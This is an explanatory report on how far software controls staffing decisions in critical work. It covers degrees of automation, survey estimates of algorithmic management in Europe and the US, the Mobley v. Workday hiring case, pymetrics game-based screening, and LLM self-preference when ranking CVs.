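# How much control software already has over who staffs critical work

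## What does it mean for software to decide who does a job?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part or all of a manager's work: hiring people, giving them shifts and tasks, watching and rating how they work, and dismissing them. Ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms depend on it to match clients with workers quickly and to supervise a large, scattered workforce, according to *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. Warehouses and logistics firms increasingly use it too.

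Software can decide who does a job without being AI. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD report on a survey of employers in six countries, defines algorithmic management to include any software that fully or partly automates a human manager's tasks. That covers both a spreadsheet macro that fills a rota and a language model that reads CVs. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses, including allocating work schedules, tracking location, checking for fatigue and sanctioning poor performance. The list omits hiring, which plainly affects who does a job. *Recital 57* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, names hiring first, before promotion, termination, task allocation and monitoring.

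A staffing decision is any decision that settles who does a job. There are four kinds: hiring, assignment, monitoring and evaluation, and dismissal. Hiring includes clearing someone for a particular post. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives hypothetical cases of both hiring and assignment to help companies work out whether the AI Act's "high-risk" rules apply to them. In a hiring case, a camera system tests the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots, and this settles whether they may fly long-haul or short-haul. In an assignment case, a public administration uses software to match doctors and teachers to posts after they pass a competitive exam.

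Monitoring, unlike the other functions, becomes a staffing decision only when the worker's score has consequences. The Commission imagines a tutoring platform that suspends a tutor's account for a month if her score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes it permanently if the low ratings continue. She can't teach any more lessons on the platform, and the Commission treats this as a termination even though no manager tells her she has lost her job.

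Not every instruction at work rises to this level. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), choosing someone's office space or lunch hour does not qualify, but a failure to promote can, and keeping someone in their current role also determines who does a job.

### Four degrees of control

Take an invented case. At six in the evening an operator in the control room of a regional electricity grid calls in sick, and somebody has to take the night shift that starts at ten. Software can have four degrees of control over who that is:

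1. It informs. The software lists the operators who are free, and the supervisor picks one.
2. It recommends. The software suggests one operator, and the supervisor books that person or somebody else.
3. It decides unless a person overrules it. The software books one operator and notifies the supervisor, who has until nine to object.
4. It decides alone. The software books one operator, and no supervisor takes part.

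Software that recommends a worker and software that books one unless overruled can look nearly identical on the supervisor's screen, with one name and two buttons. But if she is busy with a network fault and never opens the message, the recommendation leaves the shift empty, while the booking goes ahead.

Engineers have long used scales of this sort, some with as many as ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined them by separating four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can have a different degree of control at each stage. Suppose the software lists four available operators but leaves out a fifth because his licence record is out of date. The supervisor chooses freely from the list and never learns about the fifth. The software only informed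 the supervisor's choice among the four, but it decided on its own to exclude the fifth.

A system's official place on the scale may also differ from its real one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a suggestion of which candidate to hire is a recommendation if people will evaluate it, but a decision if it is applied automatically. People can make the process automatic themselves by routinely accepting the suggestions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over awarding student grants in the Netherlands. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal. The European Commission similarly states in its draft that software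 "makes decisions" even when a person formally decides, if that person relies significantly on its output.

A grid supervisor who has accepted the suggested name every night for a year may have a system that recommends on paper but comes close to deciding in practice. Perhaps she checks each suggestion and finds it sound, and the way to tell is to look at what she does with a bad one. There is some reason to worry about her attention. The US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it, and that reducing their involvement may slow their response to an emergency and, over the years, erode their skills. The warning concerns people who operate automated equipment, and approving a roster is less demanding than monitoring a radar screen. But a supervisor whose only remaining task is to object is in much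 the same position.

### Rules, optimisation and learned models

The four degrees describe how far the software's choice goes before a person can stop it, but not where the choice came from. "The software decided" can mean three different things. Suppose three licensed operators are free for an eight-hour night shift, and overtime starts after 40 hours a week.

| Operator | Years of service | Hours already on this week's roster | Overtime hours the shift would add | Score from a learned model |
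|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 40 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Ben | 6 | 32 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Carla | 2 | 38 | 6 | 0.81 |

A program can pick Ana by following a fixed rule, such as "offer the shift in order of seniority". People wrote the rule out in full, and anybody with the staff list can check the result. The European Commission does not count such programs as AI.

A program that optimises picks Ben. People choose a goal (the least overtime) and some limits (a licensed operator on every shift, a minimum rest between shifts), and the program searches for the roster that best meets the goal within those limits. For one shift the calculation is simple: each operator's overtime is their hours plus 8, minus 40, or zero if that is negative. Over a whole week the best choice is less obvious. If Ben is also the only person who can cover an extra shift on Saturday, giving him both shifts would add eight hours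 of overtime, while giving tonight's to Carla would add six, so the program now picks Carla for tonight. If Ben asks why he lost the shift, the explanation involves the entire roster, although people chose the goal and wrote it down.

A learned model picks Carla because her score of 0.81 is the highest, and nobody wrote down why she should get that score. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two ways of building such a model. One is to train it to reproduce people's past judgements. A model trained on ten years of supervisors' choices might learn their habit of phoning whoever lives closest or never says no. The other is to choose an outcome, such as a night without a recorded incident, and have the model learn what predicts it. Its predictions then depend on which incidents people bothered to record and on who got the difficult nights.

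Either model can do well on average for poor reasons. For example, essay-marking software that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' marks closely, because better essays tend to use such words, without testing whether the essay makes sense. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can read and judge documents. If asked to choose from the operators' files, it will return a name and, on request, a fluent justification. But the justification is also generated text, and it may not match the process that produced the name.

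One program can combine a fixed rule that removes anyone unlicensed, a learned model that estimates who is tired, and an optimiser that fills the roster from the remaining staff. The legal category of "AI" doesn't clearly separate these parts. The European Commission lists search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, but a few paragraphs later excludes systems that only speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. A grid company's rostering program could plausibly be classified either way.

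### Who holds the control

Suppose the program books Ana, with no supervisor involved, because the company and the union agreed on seniority order ten years ago. The software then has the most control possible on the four-step scale. In any ordinary sense, though, the negotiators decided, and the program carries out their agreement more faithfully than a harried supervisor would.

Dutch student grants show how control can move from the officials who handle cases to the people who build the software. Before the computers, as Bovens and Zouridis recount, officials had enormous leeway. One ruling gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. After a new law in 1986, the computer settled applications without any input from officials, and a person assessed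 a case only if the student lodged a formal objection. But turning the law into code meant choosing definitions and clarifying vague terms, which gave system designers, legal staff and IT experts the discretion that the officials had lost. An administrative court rejected one interpretation of the travel-expenses rules that they had built into the system.

Bovens and Zouridis were writing about agencies that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether nursing or policing would go the same way. A control room with a dozen operators is very different from a grants office, but vague terms are a problem in both. It may be unclear, for example, whether an operator is "free" if she came off shift nine hours ago or is on call for another site. If company policy doesn't cover this, a programmer has to decide, and Barocas and colleagues describe programmers in that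 position as effectively usurping the authority to define policy. The program's goal matters at least as much, because changing it from "least overtime" to "most rested operator" will put different people at the desk.

Often the people making these choices do not work for the company. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that employers should stay responsible for software they buy from vendors. They also want workers to bargain over its design, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. Their concern is workers' rights, but they assume what the Dutch case suggests, that much of the control lies with people who make decisions before the program runs.

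Software may sometimes hold the control itself, partly because code can depart from what its programmers intended. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years based on faulty software, though nobody had set that as the policy. Learned models pose a deeper problem because there may be no policy to depart from. A rough test of whether software decides is whether anybody could have worked out in advance, from what people had written down, who would be assigned tonight. A person could do this with a pencil for seniority order, and with a lot of patience and paper for the optimiser. The only way to find out whom the learned model will pick is to run it, and if no supervisor then looks at the result, it seems fair to say that the software decided. By this test, a model that only makes recommendations to a supervisor who always agrees has more control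 than a seniority program that books people without a supervisor.

Blame also becomes harder to assign. Barocas and colleagues note that software can make it seem that no one made the decision. Among managers surveyed by the OECD, the most common concern about these tools was unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

### Critical work

Critical work means jobs whose neglect or misuse could endanger many people, such as running a power grid, directing aircraft, nursing, and building or securing advanced AI systems. The EU has a related list of critical infrastructure, which in the European Commission's draft covers electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. But it is a list of systems, and jobs have to be judged individually. Electricity is on the list, but a payroll clerk at a power company is not doing critical work in this sense. Hospitals are not on it,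 even though a night nurse's work is critical.

*Recital 57* justifies EU regulation of AI in employment by citing the effects on people's careers, livelihoods and rights. Those reasons apply to grid operators too, but everybody who depends on the grid also has a stake in who is on duty, and most of them will never know who that was. An exhausted or unqualified operator may miss a fault that a rested, qualified one would have caught. A less familiar danger is misuse. A grid operator can cut power to a district, and an engineer at an AI company may be able to copy or alter a powerful model, so choosing who fills those posts also decides who gets that access. Software can also spread a mistake beyond the one control room that a supervisor's poor judgement would affect, because a bad rule repeats every night at every site that runs the program.

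Rules that aim at fairness can miss these safety risks. The European Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk category for task allocation any system that assigns work purely by workers' stated availability or by whether they hold a required accreditation, since neither depends on personal traits or behaviour. That is sensible for fairness, but safety in the control room depends on those two fields. If the accreditation field is wrong, the program can treat every employee alike and still leave an unlicensed operator in charge of the grid overnight.

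## How many workplaces leave staffing decisions to software?

Estimates of the share of workplaces that use algorithmic management range from a quarter to nine tenths. Most come from surveys of whether employers have the software or workers notice it. The published results rarely cover what happens when the software picks one person and the manager would have picked another, so they are a much better measure of how many workplaces use the software than of how much it controls staffing.

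### What employers report

The highest figures come from an OECD employer survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD sorted fifteen uses of software into tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had even one.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any type | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
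|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also tend to have more of these tools. Over three quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen types, while most Japanese adopters have only one.

Only a few of the fifteen uses determine who does a job. Allocating schedules, allocating activities and assigning clients to workers do, and sanctioning poor performance can. Recording working time alone does not. But the OECD's definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so a firm whose only tool is a digital time clock counts as an adopter. The OECD attributes its high overall adoption rates to this broad definition.

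Firms are much less likely to have tools that could lead to someone losing work. Across the six countries, 14% have software that sanctions poor performance, while 23% have software that rewards good performance. The American figure is probably well above 14%, given how common evaluation tools of all kinds are there. If the average gives each country equal weight and half of American firms have a sanctioning tool, the average for the other five countries is just under 7%. A sanction may be only a warning or a lost bonus.

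These rates don't distinguish tools that decide from tools that advise. The OECD counts partial automation too, so adoption would be just as high if every program only made suggestions. Sixty per cent of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to better information, greater speed and more autonomy for the manager. The mention of autonomy hints that the tools advise, since managers whose software had taken over their decisions would presumably report less of it. But 27% of managers who use the tools said that difficulty following the software's logic was a problem in their workplace. Managers in that position can still reject a recommendation, but they will struggle to tell when they should.

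A quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made, according to *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, an article by Desmarais for Euronews. The estimate comes from Visionary Analytics, a Lithuanian research agency that studied the subject for the European Commission. The automated decisions include recruitment, which the OECD left out. The Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025) covers the period only up to September 2023, so the figure is older than the publication date suggests.

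The Euronews article puts the figure at "1 in 4" in its headline and at eight in ten European companies in a photo caption citing the OECD. Both can be true if most firms have software that records or organises work and far fewer have software that makes a manager's decisions.

### The 42% of European employers

In November 2026 the website Social Europe introduced the article by Aloisi and De Stefano with a line contrasting employers' widespread distrust of AI in staffing matters with the 42% who "already use it". The survey behind that figure did not find that 42% of employers use AI to make staffing decisions, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

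*42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "mid-caps" surveyed use AI or algorithmic management, and a further 21% plan to. The figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, which the European Commission released in October 2026. Customer service was the most common use, named by 47% of the companies using these tools, while 36% named monitoring of performance and productivity and 30% named "logistics, planning and staff scheduling".

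EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents all three figures as shares of the companies that use AI. This must be right, because 47% of companies cannot use AI for customer service if only 42% use it at all. About 13% of all companies (30% of 42%) therefore use it for logistics, planning or scheduling, and about 15% (36% of 42%) use it for performance monitoring. Even the 13% is too high as an estimate of automated rostering, because it includes companies that use AI only to plan deliveries. Most of the companies using AI also described their use as limited and experimental.

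The survey leaves out the largest employers, which may well automate more. A separate 42% figure refers to workers rather than companies. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* cites EU research in which 42% of workers are subject to algorithmic management, with a rise to 55.5% expected within five years.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers mostly give lower figures, and their questions are more directly about schedules and tasks. The largest in Europe is AIM-WORK, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) conducted in 2024 and 2025 with more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states. According to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), 24% of workers have their schedules set automatically, and 37% say their employer uses digital tools to monitor their hours.

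Eurofound's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey produced a much smaller number for the same continent at about the same time. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that only 10% of EU employees say a computer program determines their working hours, while 18% say one allocates their tasks and 19% say one monitors their performance. The threshold is low, since the survey counts anyone who answers that a program does this to a large extent or to "some extent", according to the notes to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

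The gap between 24% and 10% may come from differences in the questions' wording. An employee whose manager adjusts a computer's draft roster every week could reasonably say both that her schedule is set automatically and that a program does not determine when she works. The two surveys may also have reached somewhat different people, and the headline figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

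In the first results of Eurofound's survey, published as *A new world of work*, 26% of workers said that a computer program decides some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision. About one worker in nine is therefore subject to such decisions and knows of no clear way to contest them.

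American workers report more automation. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, surveyed 1,273 workers for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. An automated system assigns schedules at least some of the time for 34% of respondents, and tasks for 32%, by their own account. About half of each group (16% and 15% of all workers) said this happens all the time. Among Black workers, 52% reported automated scheduling, compared with 46% of Hispanic workers and 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez links this difference to the workers' occupations and industries.

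"All the time" measures how often a workplace uses software, not how much control the software has. One hospital could have software draft every roster and have a ward manager rewrite half of each one. Another could use software only for holiday cover and publish its rosters unchanged. The software would have more control over the holiday roster in the second hospital than over any roster in the first.

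Software's power over who works is clearest on online platforms. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, an EU agency, surveyed people who work remotely through such platforms, including software developers, teachers and people who do very small paid tasks. They received almost 4,000 responses from 15 countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents have their time tracked, 67% have their communications monitored and 53% have their screens monitored. Between 20% and 27% work through platforms that immediately terminate or suspend workers whose performance falls below a threshold. More than 40% work under a system of warnings, and about a third face no performance-based sanctions.

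Eurofound places 43% of these workers under what it calls "comprehensive control". The term describes how many kinds of control a worker experiences (heavy surveillance, rankings and points, little choice of task, and sanctions), so it doesn't necessarily mean the top of the four-step scale. The category includes workers who get their tasks from human clients, and the ratings that put an account at risk also come largely from clients. The platform's software may well suspend someone on its own, but the survey shows how many workers face such a policy, not how many suspensions happen without human review.

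### Why the estimates differ so much

Suppose there are ten companies with a hundred employees each. Eight have a digital time clock. Three of those eight also have rostering software, which covers forty people in each company. One of the three issues its rosters without anyone checking them. By the OECD's method, 80% of companies have adopted algorithmic management. A survey of companies about rostering software alone would give a figure of 30%. A survey of workers about whether software schedules them would give 12%, if they all knew. Software alone decides the shifts of 4% of workers.

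The choice of respondents can raise the figure as well as lower it. *Computer in command*, by the European think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, reports that 76% of workers experience at least one form of algorithmic management. The survey covered more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries, in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing where this software is common. The result is informative about warehouses but would be a poor guide to the Danish or Swedish workforce as a whole.

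Workers often don't know what software their employer has. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that 34% of respondents to the trade union federation's survey could not say whether their workplace used algorithmic management, though most worked in information technology and telecommunications and might be expected to recognise it. Hertel-Fernandez warns that workers may also assume a system is in place when it isn't. Managers know more about what the firm has bought, though a mid-level manager in one department may not know what the recruitment team uses.

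Estimates for scheduling alone vary much less, though they still differ widely. They are 10% and 24% of workers in Europe, at most 13% of Europe's smaller companies, and 34% of workers in the United States, all far below 90%.

### Do most tools only assist managers?

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS, concluded in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) that most of these tools assist managers and do not replace them. The October 2026 Eurobarometer seems to agree. In it, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and both news reports add that only 2% of decisions are fully automated. (A poll of companies can hardly have counted decisions, so this is more likely to mean 2% of companies.)

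These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover every use of AI in the company, including customer service, and because companies are reporting on themselves. EU data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions, which gives a company a reason to say that a person decides. A head office may also mistakenly believe that its supervisors review each roster when they stopped reading them months ago.

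Research inside workplaces gives EPRS firmer support. *Algorithmic Management*, an academic article on the Weizenbaum Institute's journal site, notes that scheduling tools tend to depend on input from human managers. Managers and team leaders remain important even in food delivery and warehousing, but some of them encourage or discipline workers when an algorithm prompts them to. The article quotes a 2018 study by Briken and Taylor, who found that Amazon's "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". Amazon has not replaced the managers who work like this, but they seem to be assisting the software rather than being assisted by it.

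So EPRS is probably right that managers are still there, which makes it unlikely that software decides alone in most workplaces. But the finding doesn't distinguish between the other three degrees of control. A supervisor who picks from a list, one who follows a recommendation and one who has until nine o'clock to object to a booking would all count as managers assisted by software.

Workers' answers can't settle the matter either. An employee normally sees only the finished roster and can't tell whether her supervisor changed it. Some of the 26% of European workers who say that a program decides some part of their work may have a manager who corrects the program every week without their knowledge, while other workers may credit a manager with choices that software made.

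Adoption figures can still set an upper limit, because software cannot decide schedules at a company that does not use it for scheduling. If workers' reports are roughly accurate, software decides the schedules of at most a third of American workers. The true share excludes workers whose managers actually review the software's schedules. The limit is even lower for sanctions in most of the countries the OECD surveyed.

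The same technology can also have different effects in different countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) used the AIM-WORK data to compare EU countries. It found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management are associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe the association was generally neutral. The paper suggests that labour market institutions explain the difference. If so, two countries with identical adoption rates could differ greatly in how much the software governs people's work.

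### Critical sectors

None of these surveys reports critical work separately. The closest is Eurofound's figure for transport, where 18% of workers say a program determines when they work. That is the highest share of any sector and nearly double the average, but transport includes parcel couriers as well as train drivers and air traffic controllers. Eurofound's first results also group nurses with receptionists under health, and they have no category for electricity.

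In the United States, Hertel-Fernandez found especially high levels of automated management and surveillance in transportation and in health care support, which usually means aides and orderlies, not nurses. Utilities are grouped with mining, oil and gas. Electronic monitoring is above average in that group, but this is little evidence of who assigns the shifts. The sample is also too small for comparisons between industries. If spread evenly, the 1,273 respondents would average fewer than a hundred in each of the thirteen industries listed, for a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

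The Eurofound–ELA survey has a category of "AI services workers", more than half of whom are under comprehensive control. However, they find their work through online platforms and may have nothing to do with building or securing the most advanced AI systems. People in the most sensitive posts are too few for a general survey to pick up. Hertel-Fernandez's sample of 1,273 workers, for example, very probably included no grid operators.

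## How far does software decide who is hired?

The evidence on hiring shows what software does in individual cases in more detail than those surveys do. Researchers have obtained one vendor's records of more than four million applications, companies have let economists run experiments on real vacancies, and a large software firm has had to describe its products in court. In nearly all of this evidence, a person makes the final hiring decision, but software has more control over which applicants that person considers.

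### From application to offer

Suppose a grid company advertises ten trainee posts in its control rooms and 2,400 people apply. The form begins with knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant can work nights, and a wrong answer ends the application. Software compares the remaining CVs with the job description and ranks them. The highest-ranked applicants take an online test or play a set of games, and those who do well have an automated interview. A recruiter reads the files that are left, meets some of the applicants and makes ten offers. Many employers skip some of these stages or change their order.

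Screening covers every step of hiring before the recruiter and determines which applicants the recruiter will consider. Any of these steps can reject an applicant without a person reviewing the decision, if the employer sets it up that way.

| Stage | How an applicant can be out before anyone looks | Software's degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out questions | A disqualifying answer triggers a rejection | Decides alone (4) |
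| CV ranking | The recruiter stops reading higher up the list | Recommends (2) near the top; decides unless overruled (3) further down |
| Test or game | The employer drops everyone below a pass mark | Recommends (2) if recruiters still consider low scorers; otherwise 3 or 4 |
| Automated interview | Software scores the interview and the employer sets a pass mark | Informs (1) if a recruiter evaluates every interview; otherwise 3 or 4 |
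| Recruiter's choice | Does not arise | Informs or recommends (1 or 2) |
| Offer | Does not arise | Informs (1) |

Software that ranks CVs both recommends and rejects candidates. If a recruiter reads the top 100 CVs out of 2,400, the software has recommended an order for those 100 and rejected the other 2,300, unless she looks for them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often employers reject applicants without a person reviewing them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with CVs. In it, 73% of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically reject "up to 50%" of applications before any human review, which could be true even of an employer whose software rejects only 1%.

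A more familiar figure is that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), calls the algorithms "AI screening tools", but a program that searches CVs for a keyword is also an algorithm. The figure also doesn't show what happens to the lowest-ranked applicants.

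### Who makes the rejection?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at employers using its platform. He alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, depends partly on whether the employers or Workday's software rejected him.

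In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) distinguishes screening by employers' own rules from screening by Workday's AI. She reasoned that if the software screens applicants only by criteria the employer chose, Workday is no different from a spreadsheet the employer operates, and those applicants do not belong in the group.

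Under that distinction, rejections based on knock-out questions would normally count as the employer's decisions. When an applicant answers that she can't work nights and is rejected a second later, the software has rejected her without a person's involvement, but it has applied a rule that somebody wrote, as the program that books Ana by seniority does.

Workday's AI features are harder to place. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, so nobody could belong to a group of people whom it had failed to recommend. Judge Lin rejected this. An applicant with a "low" label could qualify, she held, even if the software cannot reject anyone automatically. She also noted that the company's website,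 as the complaint quotes it, had advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (In recruiters' jargon, to disposition an application is to give it a final status, which is usually a rejection.)

Software only informs or recommends when a recruiter reads its label alongside the CV, but it decides when it advances or rejects applications on its own. The group in the lawsuit includes people in both situations, so a win for the applicants would not by itself prove that software was rejecting them.

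Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. That total includes every rejection made through the platform, whether a recruiter, an employer's rule or an AI feature was behind it. Workday offered the number as a reason not to notify everyone who might have a claim, and Sellers repeats it as a measure of how many people the case could cover. Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had placed on the group.

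The total of 1.1 billion rejections also does not prove that software made them. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the rejections were spread evenly across those organisations over about four and a half years, each would have sent roughly 85 per working day, which a few recruiters could do by hand. The real distribution is surely much less even, and a few recruiters could not keep up at a popular employer with thousands of applications a day.

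The applicants' own evidence suggests that software made some of the rejections. Mobley received one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. Probably no recruiter read that application, but the timing doesn't show that AI rejected it, because a knock-out question would produce the same email at the same hour. Four other applicants each reported at least one "automated" rejection email for a job whose requirements they met. Those emails are weaker evidence of an automated decision, because a recruiter who clicks "reject" may also trigger an automatic message.

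On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. In its two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each employer chooses whether to switch on the AI features, and that the employer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the applicants challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants recruiters might want to approach.

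More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. Of the employers in the applicants' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the three features and nearly 500 had not. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. This is poor evidence that the features make no difference, since people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected by everybody. But it does suggest that many rejections on Workday's platform happen without the disputed AI. If those employers are typical, fewer than one in five uses it.

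The filings do not include the number of applicants the software rejected. The legal news service Law360 reports that a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests of its tools, so those will also stay confidential. Judge Lin is due to hear Workday's two motions on 9 March 2027.

### Language models that read CVs

Employers increasingly use LLMs to rank CVs, and applicants use LLMs to write them. This is a problem because language models tend to rate their own text above equally good text by people or other models, which is called self-preference.

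*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether LLMs favour CVs they have written themselves, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common. Several LLMs, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, produced their own versions of each CV and then judged the versions against each other. After adjustment for content quality, the models' bias towards their own text over the human-written original ranged from 67% to 82%.

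These percentages seem to be margins of preference, where zero would mean no bias, rather than the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own text. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own CVs over GPT-4o's by 28% and over LLaMA's by 69%. If the 28% were a share of comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 would have chosen its own CVs less than half the time. GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference between their own text and that of other models, so the more dependable finding is that applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage.

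To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If 20 of every 100 human-written CVs made the list, 25 to 32 of every 100 AI-written ones would. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture, the arts and automotive work.

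Two simple remedies reduced the bias against human-written CVs by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. The researchers either told the model to ignore where a CV came from and consider only its substance, or combined its assessment with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. With reductions of that size, a bias of 80% would fall to between 30% and 66%, which still leaves a sizeable advantage for applicants who use the right chatbot.

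Newer models have since replaced those used in the experiment, and simulated shortlists can't show how much weight real recruiters give to a model's ranking. Still, the mechanism can work with any model, as long as employers and applicants use the same one. The software then favours some applicants without anyone at the company having chosen this. No grid company would decide to favour engineers whose CVs came from its own vendor's chatbot, and an audit that compares results by race and sex would be unlikely to reveal that its software was doing so.

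### Tests and games

Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. Workday says its software only connects employers to other companies' AI. Outsiders know more about pymetrics' screening than about any other vendor's, because pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records and had no power to edit or veto their research.

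The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of which have revenues of at least $5 billion. Applicants play 12 or 16 games, which measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random profiles in pymetrics's database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those who play more like the current employees. A score above 0.5 produces "recommend", and a score below 0.5 produces "do not recommend".

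The employer influences the result mainly by choosing which employees to train the model on. It does not have to say what makes them good at the job. The study did not test whether the scores predict performance. The method needs a large workforce. A control room with a dozen operators could not supply 50 examples, so a grid company would have to combine its operators with those from other control rooms or use a model trained on another employer's staff.

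On average, each position attracts 2,404 applications, and the software does not recommend 41.8% of them, or about a thousand.

The researchers could not see what happened after the recommendation, so they are inferring that employers reject those thousand people. They argue that no recruiter can review 2,404 applications by hand and that employers typically turn away anyone the software does not recommend. This is plausible for vacancies of that size. The inference is weaker where there are fewer applications, or where clients receive their results as three colours or five bands instead of a simple yes or no. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Fabris and others in which 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist.

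Officially, pymetrics recommends candidates. But if a recruiter could open the files of those it doesn't recommend and never does, the software decides unless a person overrules it. If the employer's system sends the rejections without involving her, the software decides alone. The vendor's records look the same in all three cases.

The study also found racial differences that are less visible when all of the vendor's results are combined. US regulators become concerned when an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes this test. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from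 Black applicants. If the software had recommended each group at the same rate in the positions that failed the test for Black or Asian applicants, it would have made about 40,000 more recommendations. Most applicants did not state their race, so the researchers think they have underestimated the problem.

### Rejected everywhere

A recruiter with odd tastes affects one employer's applicants, who can apply elsewhere. Applicants have less of that protection under algorithmic monoculture, where many employers use the same or similar selection software and its errors and preferences repeat across them.

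The pymetrics records include 42 models that more than one company used. An applicant who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both, so she had one chance when she might reasonably have thought she had two. Few people in the data applied to two such employers.

A milder version is much more common. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them whenever she applies to another of its clients. Each client's model may weigh the results differently, but they all use the same few hours of play, so a headache that afternoon could count against her for most of a year.

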